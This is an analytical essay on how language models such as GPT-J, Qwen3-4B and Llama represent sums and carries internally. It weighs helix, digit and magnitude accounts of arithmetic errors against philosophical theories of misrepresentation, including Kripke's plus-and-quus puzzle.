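The two interventions only partly meet the later criteria, because the researchers don't report checking that other information in the states stayed the same. The closest test of whether a model uses the helix code itself is Kantamneni and Tegmark's deletion of the helix's dimensions. Deleting them doesn't test for misrepresentation, which Harding recommends looking for on inputs that a system gets wrong.

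### A good map used badly

Harding includes misrepresentation as a criterion because she wants representations to explain failures as well as successes. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves it out. For Yetman, a state represents a feature, whether or not the system succeeds, if it carries information about the feature that the system can exploit, if exploiting that information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and if the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

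Yetman gives the example of a traveller who always gets lost because they hold a map of Toronto the wrong way round relative to the compass. It is still a map of Toronto. By the same reasoning, a model could have the right number in a form that its later layers depend on, and those layers could still turn it into the wrong answer every time. If GPT-J always answered 170 to sums of 180, as in the case that was awkward for Millikan's theory, its answer helix could still represent the sum. But Yetman's conditions don't determine whether the helix would stand for 170 or 180, because it carries the same information either way.

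An inaccurate representation can also lead to success. Yetman imagines a second map that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who uses only the highways could still rely on it. Likewise, an answer helix may be far from its correct position in sums the model gets right.

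## What goes wrong in carry and off-by-one errors?

An inaccurate internal state does the most damage when the next step turns it into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to carry. Wen and colleagues attribute off-by-one errors to this step. They tested Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, on 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers. The model got 86% of the digits right but only 28% of the complete sums.

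### How the states are arranged

To write the hundreds digit of 123+392+136, the model needs the sum of the hundreds column, 1+3+1 = 5, and the carry from the tens column, which is 1. The digit is therefore 6. With three operands, the carry can be 0, 1 or 2.

Wen and colleagues recorded the residual stream after the last layer, mainly where the model writes the fifth digit of the answer. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so no error in their data results from an earlier one. They then projected the states into two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together.

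On the map, the states form ten groups, one for each digit the model writes. Within a group, they separate by carry. For example, a 3 from a column sum of 3 with no carry lies apart from a 3 from a column sum of 2 with a carry of 1. States with the same column sum form a path through neighbouring groups. For example, the path for a column sum of 1 runs through the groups for 1, 2 and 3 as the carry goes from 0 to 2.

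Most of the wrong digits were on the stretches between two groups. In one analysis of the fifth digit, 657 of the 705 errors (93%) were off by one. UMAP can distort distances, but Wen and colleagues found the same order along the paths in the model's original 2,560 dimensions.

### The carry potential

The paths suggest that the model tracks a continuous quantity and then converts it into a whole-number carry. Wen and colleagues call this quantity the carry potential, Φ. If r₁ is the sum of the column just to the right of the current digit, r₂ the sum of the next column, and so on, then

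Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

For the hundreds digit of 123+392+136, the potential is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. This is the sum of the lower two columns, 23+92+36 = 151, divided by 100. Rounding it down gives the true carry, 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model rounds down a noisy version, Φ + ε, where ε is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the chance of a wrong carry is

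P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The value of σ that best fits Qwen3-4B's errors is about 0.05. At a potential of 0.98, noise above 0.02 is enough to produce a false carry. That is 0.4 standard deviations, which happens about 34% of the time.

| Carry potential | True carry | Chance of a wrong carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 2% |
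| 0.98 | 0 | 34% |
| 1.02 | 1 | 34% |
| 1.50 | 1 | Almost none |

The model's off-by-one errors followed this pattern (R² = 0.80), with peaks near whole numbers and few errors halfway between them. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern, with noise of about 0.05 and 0.07, but the first and last digits of Qwen3-4B's answers did not.

The noise also grows with the number of operands, to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the model would get even a potential of 1.50 wrong about 5% of the time. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its attention more thinly over longer problems, but they did not test this.

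"Noise" is a slightly misleading name for the deviation, because Qwen3-4B always wrote its most probable digit and so would make the same mistake each time it saw the same problem. The deviation must depend on the problem's digits in some way that nobody has worked out. Some of it could be a scheme error, if certain combinations of digits always shift the potential in the same direction.

This account also fits multiplication poorly, though carries may still matter there. Bolton and colleagues found that 64% and 85% of the wrong digits in the two highest columns of Qwen3.5-2B's products were off by one, but only the longest problems reached those columns.

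### Pushing states across a boundary

Wen and colleagues tested whether moving a state along a path would change the digit. They took the average state for a correct 4 with a carry of 1 and the average state for a correct 5 with a carry of 2. Both have a column sum ending in 3, so they lie on the same path. They then pushed four states along the line between the two averages.

| Carry potential | Correct digit | Digit written | Push that changed the digit |
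|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | +0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |

States with a potential near 2 needed smaller pushes, as the account predicts. But the direction of the push also runs from states that produce a 4 to states that produce a 5. After the last layer, the model only has to normalise the state and score the digits, so the push would raise the score of 5 whether or not it affected the carry. A better test would apply the same push to a state that is about to produce a 7. If the direction represents the carry, the digit should become 8.

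### Is the potential wrong, or the choice of digit?

Wen and colleagues conclude that models often hold the correct potential but choose the wrong digit, which would be a readout failure. In their formula, however, the noise is in the potential and the rounding is perfect, which would make the error a misrepresentation.

We can't tell from the error rates whether the noise is in the potential or in the carry threshold. Adding 0.03 to the potential has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.97, so both kinds of noise produce the same curve.

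A correction method provides evidence that the correct potential survives. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to decode the last digit of the column sum and another to decode the potential, both from the final state. They added the two results to get a digit, and replaced the model's digit when it was inconsistent with them. With a margin of 0.1 on the potential, this raised digit accuracy from 86.26% to 89.56%.

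In an ablation with no margin, they replaced one decoded value at a time with the true one.

| Column sum | Carry | Digit accuracy | Model's wrong digits corrected | Model's right digits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded | Decoded | 86.7% | 42.3% | 93.9% |
| Decoded | True | 96.0% | 69.3% | 99.0% |
| True | Decoded | 90.5% | 65.4% | 94.6% |

Supplying the true carry helped more than supplying the true column sum, so Wen and colleagues infer that the noisy potential is the main bottleneck. This conflicts with their claim that the potential is usually correct.

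The ablation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures the probes more than the model. Without a margin, the final answer is always the probes' digit, even when the model's digit differs. About half of the mistakes in the decoded carry were on digits that the model had written correctly. On the digits the model got wrong, using the true carry helped only slightly more than using the true column sum. The large share of off-by-one errors is better evidence that carries are the problem, since a mistake in the column sum could be any size.

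The last row also roughly shows where the errors occur. When the column sum is correct, the digit is right only if the decoded carry is right. So the probe decoded the right carry for 65.4% of the model's wrong digits and a wrong carry for the other 34.6%. If the probe reads what the model uses, about two thirds of the errors were readout failures and one third were misrepresentations.

That condition is doubtful. The probe is a small network trained to output the true potential, so it may rely on information the model ignores. The final state also comes after most of the readout. In Qwen3-4B, probes can decode the digit well from about layer 24, but the model's own scoring step can't extract it until about layer 30. A more informative test would decode the potential between those layers, using only the digits the model gets wrong.

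### A small inaccuracy and a wrong digit

Suppose the true potential is 0.98 and the model's state is 1.01. The state is off by only 0.03, but the digit is wrong. Whether this counts as misrepresentation depends partly on what the state represents.

If the state that leads to the wrong digit represents a size, it is slightly inaccurate. The same deviation of 0.03 would be harmless at a potential of 1.50, where it gives 1.53. In Cummins's terms, the two states are equally accurate but not equally effective. A state that leads to a right digit can even be less accurate than one that leads to a wrong digit, because a potential of 1.50 can be off by 0.10 without changing the carry. An explanation of the error therefore has to include both the state's inaccuracy and how close the sum is to a boundary.

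If the state represents only that there is a carry of 1, it is false. Theories on which a state's content depends on how later processes use it favour this description, since the later layers use the state to decide which digit to write. A map that places a house three metres too far east is good enough for finding the house, but if a border runs beside the house, the map may put it in the wrong country. The map is then wrong for someone who uses it only to find out which country the house is in.

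The error at 1.01 is a misrepresentation on either description. The readout correctly rounds 1.01 down to 1, and it couldn't recover 0.98 unless that value were also available elsewhere. If the state were at 0.98 and the model still carried, the error would be a readout failure. The distinction therefore still holds when accuracy is graded, but individual cases are hard to classify because most errors occur close to a boundary, where a small probe error can change the classification.

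Researchers count only the model's most probable digit, which also makes the error look more all-or-nothing than it is. Suppose states are typically off by 0.05, and potentials just above and just below 1 are equally common. A state at 1.01 then means the carry is 1 with a probability of about 58%, so a model trained to predict text should give the two possible digits similar probabilities. That prediction would be reasonable even when the more probable digit is wrong. Kadlčík and colleagues' finding that models give their wrong answers lower probabilities is consistent with this.

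### The one-digit lookahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose a rival explanation in which the model predicts the carry from the sum of the next column alone, without estimating a continuous quantity. In their account, the model gets the carry right when that sum determines it, and otherwise guesses between the two possible carries.

In 147+293, the tens digits sum to 13, so there is a carry into the hundreds whatever the units are. In 147+255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the carry depends on the units, which the model does not use. A sum of 9 is the only ambiguous case when adding two numbers, but with three numbers, sums of 8, 9, 18 and 19 are all ambiguous.

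Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this rule gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time when adding two three-digit numbers. Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma 7B scored 97.1% and Mistral 7B 94.6%. However, the calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. In fact, 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9, rather than 1 in 19, so the rule should be right about 95% of the time.

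In a test on 100 sums of each type, the models got the first digit right at least 99% of the time when the next column summed to anything but 9. When it summed to 9, Mistral got 77% right with a carry and 71% without, and Gemma got 81% and 86%. The rule predicts 50% accuracy in these cases, so the models must use some information from the units.

Noise of 0.05 would give about 69% with a carry and 76% without one, if all pairs of units digits are equally likely. These figures are closer to the results, although the noise level comes from a different model and a three-operand task. The two explanations differ more clearly on individual sums.

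| Sum | Next column | Carry potential | Wrong first digit: lookahead | Wrong first digit: noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 13 | 1.40 | 0% | Almost 0% |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 150 + 240 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 149 + 249 | 8 | 0.98 | 0% | 34% |

The published averages pool sums like these, so they don't allow a direct comparison. One error that Wen and colleagues report counts against a strict lookahead. When adding three twelve-digit numbers, the model wrote a 9 instead of an 8 where the next column summed to 7. Even the largest possible carry into that column, 2, would bring it only to 9, so the lookahead rule would never carry there. The potential was about 0.90, and at that value the noise account predicts a false carry about 2% of the time.

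Baeumel and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' states just before the first digit of the answer. The tens digit was easier to decode than the units digit, which the probes got right less than 24% of the time in Gemma and Mistral. They infer that the models ignore the units, but the noise account also predicts these probe results. Changing the units column by one moves the potential by only 0.01, a fifth of the noise, so a model could use an approximate value of the units without encoding the exact digit.

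The lookahead explanation does better than the noise account when there are more operands. More operands allow larger carries and make more column sums ambiguous, so the lookahead rule predicts that first-digit accuracy falls to about 88% with four operands and 54% with eleven. When the prompt included a worked example, Mistral and Gemma roughly followed this decline, although their accuracy was somewhat below the prediction with eight or more operands. The noise account can fit the decline only with a higher noise level for each extra operand. The close carry errors that Bie and colleagues found in larger models are broadly compatible with both explanations.

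Both explanations could be partly right. A model might estimate the next column precisely and the columns after it only roughly. Its errors would then depend on the potential, but less smoothly than the noise formula predicts.

### What this implies for the helix code

The helix code should produce few off-by-one errors, because its short-period circles place neighbouring numbers far apart. Most of the off-by-one errors in this section come from models that write one digit per token, so they are weak evidence about GPT-J, which writes a whole sum as a single token.

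Llama 3 8B has tokens of up to three digits, so the answers to Baeumel and colleagues' three-digit sums fit in a single token. The model got the first digit of these answers right at least 99% of the time, even when the next column summed to 9. It had much more trouble with six-digit sums such as 111,382+111,634, where the answer takes two tokens and a carry from the tens column passes through the hundreds column into the first token. Accuracy dropped sharply on the last digit of that first token.

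Llama may still treat the digits of a token separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, identified groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond mainly to the units, tens or hundreds. In one example, replacing the units group's activations during 347+231 = 578 with those from 261+512 = 773 changes the answer to 573. Such replacements changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. If a model builds the digits separately, a carry has to pass between them even inside one token, and errors could occur there. The main experiments used only sums without carries, so they don't show whether this happens.

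Wen and colleagues also note that the states for 9 and 0 are far apart in Qwen3-4B, whereas a circle of period 10 would make them neighbours. This is evidence against such a circle in the final state, but earlier layers could still contain one.

Part of the noise account may apply to GPT-J. If its off-by-ten errors come from a noisy estimate of the sum's size, they should occur regardless of the operands' last digits. A noisy carry would instead produce errors mainly when the last digits sum to 9 or 10, where the potential is 0.9 or 1.0. Kantamneni and Tegmark's test for missed carries was not designed to find such a cluster. Counting GPT-J's off-by-ten errors for each sum of last digits, from 0 to 18, would show whether they cluster at 9 and 10.

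## Do the features stand for exact numbers, or for digits, remainders and rough sizes?

Suppose that GPT-J answers 63 when the correct sum is 73, and that the answer helix itself has shifted to the position for 63. The state is at 226.8° instead of 262.8° on the circle of period 100, and ten steps too low on the line. Its positions on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 are unchanged, because 63 and 73 are both odd and both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 or by 10. How much of this state is false depends on what its parts stand for. The table compares four interpretations of these parts and includes an off-by-one error for contrast.

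| Reading | 63 instead of 73 | 70 instead of 69 |
|---|---|---|
| One exact number | The whole state is false | The whole state is false |
| Separate digits | The tens digit is false | Both digits are false |
| Remainders and a rough size | Only the size can be false | All three remainders are false, and the size is about right |
| One quantity along a line | The value is ten too low | The value is one too high |

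Some of these readings are compatible. In the numeral "73", the 7 stands for seven tens, the 3 for three units, and the whole for 73. Likewise, the parts of the helix could stand for remainders and a size while the whole state stands for an exact number, provided the parts determine that number.

Whether the features together stand for an exact number depends on how rough the size is. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 3. Suppose the correct sum is 73. If the slow parts of the code (the line and the circle of period 100) represent the sum as between 58 and 67, a last digit of 3 narrows it to 63, so both the size and the whole state are false. If they represent only that the sum is between 50 and 80, every part of the state is true, and the wrong answer arises when the readout has to choose among 53, 63 and 73.

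### Separate digits

The view that the features stand for digits comes from Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They noticed that models' wrong answers often look like the right one without being close to it in value. For 132+238+324+139, which is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000, and most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, often not the units digit.

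They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differ in only one digit. It was wrong on 6% of pairs when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. A model that compared two noisy quantities should confuse 121 with 122 far more often than 121 with 821.

Levy and Geva then trained a circular probe for each digit on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested the probes on the other 200. The probes got every digit right for an average of 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, across layers from layer 3 onwards. Mistral, unlike Llama, has one token per digit, so the result doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits numbers. Probes for digits in most other number bases rarely exceeded 20% accuracy. A probe that gave each number its own position on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time.

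These probes don't show that the helix code's circle of period 100 represents the tens digit. On a circle for the tens digit, all the numbers from 70 to 79 share one position and 69 is 36° away from 70, whereas on the circle of period 100, neighbouring numbers are always 3.6° apart. But if a probe turns that circle back by 16.2°, every number lies within 16.2° of the right position for its tens digit, and the probe decodes a wrong digit only beyond 18°. A smooth code with little noise could therefore pass the test. Noise would cause mistakes mainly on numbers ending in 0 or 9, which are closest to the boundaries, so sorting the probe's errors by last digit would help distinguish the two codes.

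Levy and Geva moved a number's state in Llama 3 8B to the opposite side of one digit's circle, which should change that digit by five, and asked the model to add 0 to the number. For example, moving the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, and a number close to it in about half. Pushing the state along a straight line towards a chosen number succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore have some effect on the answer, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also represent numbers in other ways, or may copy some of the information elsewhere before the layer they changed.

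### Remainders and a rough size

Zhou and colleagues proposed that models add by combining two operations, which they call approximation and classification. They converted the output of each layer in their fine-tuned GPT-2-XL into scores for possible answers. For 15+93 (108), the MLP at layer 33 raised the scores of all the even numbers. Other layers raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, and most MLPs also raised the scores of numbers close to 108. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's provisional answer was often within ten of the right one but seldom exactly right.

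The filtering experiments also show what the MLPs and attention layers each contribute. Removing the slow waves from the MLPs produced off-by-ten errors, but removing them from the attention layers left accuracy at 99.1%. Removing the fast waves from the MLPs left it at 98.1%. The size therefore comes mainly from the MLPs and the last digit mainly from the attention layers. The MLPs must also help compute remainders, because removing the fast waves from both cut accuracy to 27.1%, much lower than removing them from attention alone.

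Zhou and colleagues also explain why the size can be rough. The model has difficulty placing the peak of a wave with a period of 520 exactly at 108, but it only has to give numbers near 108 more weight than distant ones, because waves with short periods distinguish between those nearby numbers.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a replacement model whose 30 million features are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how the features affect one another. For 36+59, one pathway combines approximate values and estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. An estimate of 89 would have given 85, ten too small.

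The evidence from this method is indirect because the replacement model only approximates Claude. Lindsey and colleagues report that tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they treat the traced pathways as hypotheses about the original model.

Later work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B supports the idea of separate remainders, but it places the computation in 28 neurons of an MLP, not in the attention layers. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, an online explanation of this mechanism, describes each circle as doing its own small addition. For 6+8, the circle of period 5 adds the remainders 1 and 3 to get 4. The circle of period 10 adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which leaves a remainder of 4.

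Two of the 28 neurons handle the circle of period 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This is good evidence that the model depends on one part of the code to distinguish odd sums from even ones.

Feucht and colleagues also provide the best evidence that the parts work together as a number. To answer "what month is six months after August?", Llama first computes 6+8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the internal state for the sum from month questions into ordinary additions, the model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high. The states for 9 and 21 remained distinct, although both correspond to September. Two different tasks use the same state, and describing it as the number 14 explains both uses more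 simply than a list of remainders does.

The answers that were 100 too high show a limit of this description. A state from a month question sometimes led the model to answer 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama may not represent the hundreds in these questions, because the sums are always small. The state would then represent only that the sum leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 100.

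Accurate remainders don't guarantee correct addition. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* probed the state at the answer position for remainders of the operands and of the sum. The model's internal representation improved, but its accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers.

### Many small patterns

Nikankin and colleagues took the 3,200 neurons in Llama 3 8B that matter most for each arithmetic operation and sorted them by the problems they respond to most strongly. They matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns, such as a range of values, a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal operands. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the problems that fit it fell from 95% by an average of about 29 percentage points.

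If the features stand for digits, remainders and rough sizes, a wrong answer doesn't require any neuron to misrepresent the sum. If the correct sum is 73, a neuron that represents a result between 60 and 80 is right, but it supports 63 as much as 73. The model answers 63 if the neurons that separate the two numbers contribute too little. This fits the finding that the right answer gets weaker support on failed problems.

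The heuristics and the helix may partly describe the same mechanism. A neuron that follows a wave with a long period responds to a broad range of numbers, and one that follows a wave of period 10 responds to a single last digit. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their categories by what humans can recognise. Neurons that respond to equal operands fit the helix less easily, since it has no component for comparing two numbers.

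*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that these neurons do the same work whether arithmetic is written in symbols, in Python code or as word problems. In the three Llama 3 models studied, many of the same neurons mattered in all three formats. The researchers then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

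This result traces the failures to the neurons' activations, but it doesn't show whether the model represented the sum wrongly or represented it correctly and then misread it. In the 8B model, the copied activations came from layer 16 onwards, so they probably included those of neurons that turn the sum into scores.

Different models may use different features. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch to add numbers that each fit in a single token. They found that this task allows several strategies, and that the representation a model learned depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts its weights during training. Evidence that Llama represents remainders separately is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-J does.

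### One quantity along a line

A circle doesn't have a largest position, so it is hard to compare two numbers using circles alone. Partly for this reason, Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a component that represents size. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, make the strongest case for one. They gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and trained a linear probe to predict the logarithm of each number. The predictions correlated very closely with the true values in every layer, and a non-linear probe had no clear advantage.

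However, a close correlation is easy to achieve when the numbers differ so much in size. A probe that decoded only the number of digits would reach an R² of about 0.99 if each length were equally common and the numbers of each length were spread evenly. In the first layer, Zhu and colleagues' predictions did form flat bands, one for each length. At every layer, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true value, a margin of about 50,000 for a number near five million.

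They also pushed the model's states along the direction the probe had found, and the model gave a larger answer in up to 73% of cases. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the experiment shows that the model uses some information about size, but not that it uses an exact value.

Another of their experiments supports the digit reading. In 5678+1234, they replaced Mistral's activations at the 6 with those for a 9, and the answer rose by exactly 300. The probe could also decode 123 from the model's state at the 3 in 1234, but changing that state affected only the tens digit, so the model was not using the full 123 there.

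To find an exact sum, a model that knows the last digit must also estimate the sum to within about five. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say (2026)* reports that linear probes on Mistral 7B had a median error of 2.3% on artificial prompts with a fixed format and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. An error of 2.3% is less than five for sums up to about 217, but an error of 19% is less than five only for sums up to about 26. The 2.3% figure probably overstates the precision, because the probes had adapted to the format of the prompts.

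Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, argues that size is the dominant part of the code. He measured the distances between the states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The distances followed the differences between the numbers' logarithms much better than the differences between the numbers themselves. Logarithmic size explained 55% to 63% of the variation, and the number of digits explained 8% to 15%.

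But 16 of the 26 numbers are multiples of ten, which all have the same position on the three short circles, so the experiment could hardly detect the parts of the helix code that separate neighbouring numbers. Cacioli also found that the later layers, where the logarithmic pattern is clearest, seem to use it least. In those layers, pushing states along the size direction affected the model's comparisons only 1.2 times as much as pushing them in random directions, compared with 4.1 times in the early layers.

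### Approximate number in animals and infants

Philosophers and psychologists have debated a similar question about minds that estimate number without counting. Human adults, infants and many animals can often see which of two groups is larger. Their success depends on the ratio between the groups' sizes rather than the difference, which is known as Weber's law. In experiments that Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke published in 2000, six-month-old infants distinguished 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. When Cacioli asked Llama to compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", it needed a difference of about 20%, similar to what humans need. Mistral did not show this pattern.

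Some critics argue that a system this imprecise doesn't represent numbers at all, because numbers are exact and a state that can't distinguish 12 from 13 seems to represent neither. The cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez proposed calling such abilities "quantical" instead of numerical. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that the system represents magnitudes more basic than numbers.

The philosopher Jacob Beck described a related limit. An animal might be able to represent that 40 is fewer than 50 and that 38 is fewer than 50, but not that 38 is fewer than 40. The states it uses to represent quantities don't combine as freely as concepts do. In 2012 Beck concluded that the content of these states is not conceptual, which leaves open whether it is numerical.

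Sam Clarke and Beck argued in 2021 that the system does represent numbers. They held that imprecision affects how a system represents something, not what it represents. Someone who judges the length of a table by eye will be imprecise, for example, but is still judging length. Núñez and colleagues replied that perceiving a quantity is different from representing a number, which they said depends on symbols. The psychologist Charles Gallistel suggested that the brain represents both a magnitude and its precision.

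Clarke and Beck's argument applies fairly well to the slow parts of the helix code, which can be about the sum of 37 and 36 even if they are usually off by two or three. But the argument doesn't show that their content is exactly 73. A noisy slow component could represent an exact value that is usually slightly wrong, such as 74, or an approximate one that is usually right, such as "about 74". On either description, a component shifted by ten misrepresents the sum, as long as the approximate value covers fewer than ten numbers on either side.

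The comparison with an infant's estimate also fails for the code as a whole, because the estimate has nothing like the short circles, which keep 38 and 40 well apart. Beck's limit might apply to the line and the circle of period 100, but GPT-J can use its other circles to separate numbers that are hard to tell apart on those two.

Researchers could test Gallistel's suggestion in GPT-J. If the answer helix represents its own precision, its radius on the circle of period 100 might shrink when the model's estimate of the sum's size is imprecise. They could compare the radius for right and wrong answers to problems with the same correct sum. A smaller radius for the wrong answers would suggest that the state represents a range of possible sums, which might include the right one.

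### What errors reveal about content

Levy and Geva infer from the pattern of errors that models represent digits. They reason that noise moves a state towards its neighbours, so common mistakes reveal which numbers have similar states. One objection is that the mistakes reveal only how the representation is built, not what it stands for. A car can show the distance it has travelled on a row of number wheels or on a dial with a needle. A slipped wheel may make the reading wrong by 10 or 100 kilometres, and a slightly bent needle may make it wrong by one or two. Both instruments represent the same distance, although they fail differently.

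This reply is right that the features could stand for exact numbers even if the errors are scattered. GPT-J's tendency to be wrong by exactly ten doesn't show that it represents remainders instead of sums. The errors may also come partly from the readout, so they don't always show which states are similar.

Despite this reply, errors can still be evidence of what the features represent. The tens wheel can be wrong while the units wheel is right, which is a good reason to treat each wheel as representing something separate. The same applies to the parts of the helix, especially when researchers cause the errors themselves, as Feucht and colleagues did by switching off the two parity neurons and Zhou and colleagues did by filtering out the slow waves. These experiments are stronger evidence for separate contents than the models' own errors, because the researchers know which part they disturbed.

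Correct answers also limit what the slow parts can represent, at least on theories that tie content to successful use. GPT-J gets most of its sums right, so it usually distinguishes 73 from 63, and within the helix only the slow parts can make this distinction. If they represented only that the sum was between 50 and 80, the helix would not explain why GPT-J usually answers 73. To explain its successes, the represented size must be precise enough to exclude 63, so a state shifted by ten misrepresents the sum.

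The argument depends on the helix, rather than another part of the network, separating 73 from 63. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to ranges of the operands, and these might separate the two numbers instead. Kantamneni and Tegmark's main patching result doesn't rule this out, because they measured how much the helix raises the score of the right answer. Inserting the fitted state for 73 might raise the score of 63 almost as much. Recording both scores after the replacement would show whether the helix alone can distinguish 73 from 63.

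## Could the model be correctly computing something other than addition?

Suppose a model answers 63 to 45+28, when the correct sum is 73. A sceptic could say that the model made no mistake because it was never adding. It was correctly computing some other function, which gives 63 for 45 and 28. If so, neither the helix code nor the readout went wrong.

### Plus and quus

The argument comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 and who now answers 125 to 68+57. A sceptic claims that this person has always used "plus" to mean "quus", a function that equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise equals 5. On that reading, the right answer is 5. The person's past answers can't refute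 the sceptic because they fit quus as well as plus.

One reply is that people mean whatever function they are disposed to compute, including on problems they have never seen. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. In the encyclopedia's example, Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19+19. If dispositions determined meaning, Smith's "+" would mean addition without carrying, and 28 would be correct. Jackman explains that Kripke is asking what someone should have answered, not what they would have answered.

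Kripke also considers an adding machine. A real machine can break down, and he argues that only its designer's intentions determine what counts as a breakdown. This argument is hard to apply to GPT-J, because nobody designed it to add.

### Building the deviant function

A model that always outputs its most probable token gives the same answer each time it sees the same prompt. Let M(a, b) be the model's answer to a+b. By definition, the model always computes M correctly. For GPT-J, M equals the sum on 80.5% of the 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, and on some of the other pairs M isn't a number.

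Several simpler functions also give 63 for 45+28.

| Function | 45 + 28 | 37 + 25 | 41 + 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 73 | 62 | 79 |
| Addition without carrying | 63 | 52 | 79 |
| Addition, except that 45+28 is 63 | 63 | 62 | 79 |
| Addition, but ten less if the sum is 70 or more | 63 | 62 | 69 |

Testing more sums can rule out some of these alternatives. A model that never carried from the units to the tens would get 45% of two-digit sums wrong. GPT-J gets far fewer wrong, and its errors don't cluster on sums that need a carry. But no test can rule out M, because M matches everything the model does.

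The philosopher David Lewis replied that some functions are more natural than others. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", so it is a less eligible meaning. This reply works fairly well when errors are scattered, because M is then addition with a list of about 1,950 exceptions, but it works badly when errors are systematic. Addition without carrying is arguably simpler than addition, so Lewis's criterion might imply that Smith adds perfectly. Paul Boghossian also doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions.

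### Horses and cows at night

A similar problem arises for internal states. The philosopher Fred Dretske and others tried to explain representation in terms of information, so that a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, illustrates the flaw in this theory with an example it tentatively credits to Jerry Fodor. Someone looking out the window at night mistakes a cow for a horse. If the state that normally responds to horses also responds to cows at night, it correlates with "horse, or cow at night". The theory then implies that the state represents exactly this, so the state is never wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

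The answer helix has the same problem. Suppose it lies at 226.8° on the circle of period 100 whenever the sum is 63, and also when the prompt is 45+28, whose sum is 73. Under an information theory, this position could mean "the sum is 63, or the problem is 45+28". That is always true, so the helix code would not misrepresent anything.

### What training favoured

Millikan's and Shea's theories avoid this result by tying content to a history of success. Wentworth and Petersen use the heart as an analogy. Its function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped ancestral animals survive. The heart also makes a thumping noise, but this isn't part of its function because the noise didn't help them survive. A heart that stops pumping has therefore failed to perform its function.

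Training gives a language model a similar standard. When "45+28=73" occurs in the training text, the learning algorithm raises the score of 73 and lowers the scores of the alternatives, including 63. Training would push the model towards 63 only if the text contained that mistake. So training was pushing the model towards addition, even though it ended up computing M. This is a good reply to the sceptic when the errors are scattered.

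The bias towards smaller answers is harder to assess, because training may have favoured it. Suppose the model's other evidence supports 63 and 73 equally, and 63 is 1.2 times as common in similar text. The best prediction then gives 63 a probability of 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. Even if training shaped the model to compute the sum with a downward adjustment, as a sceptic could say, the adjustment helps only because the model hasn't worked out the sum, and it makes the prediction worse whenever the text continues with 73. So training can explain the bias without making 63 the right answer.

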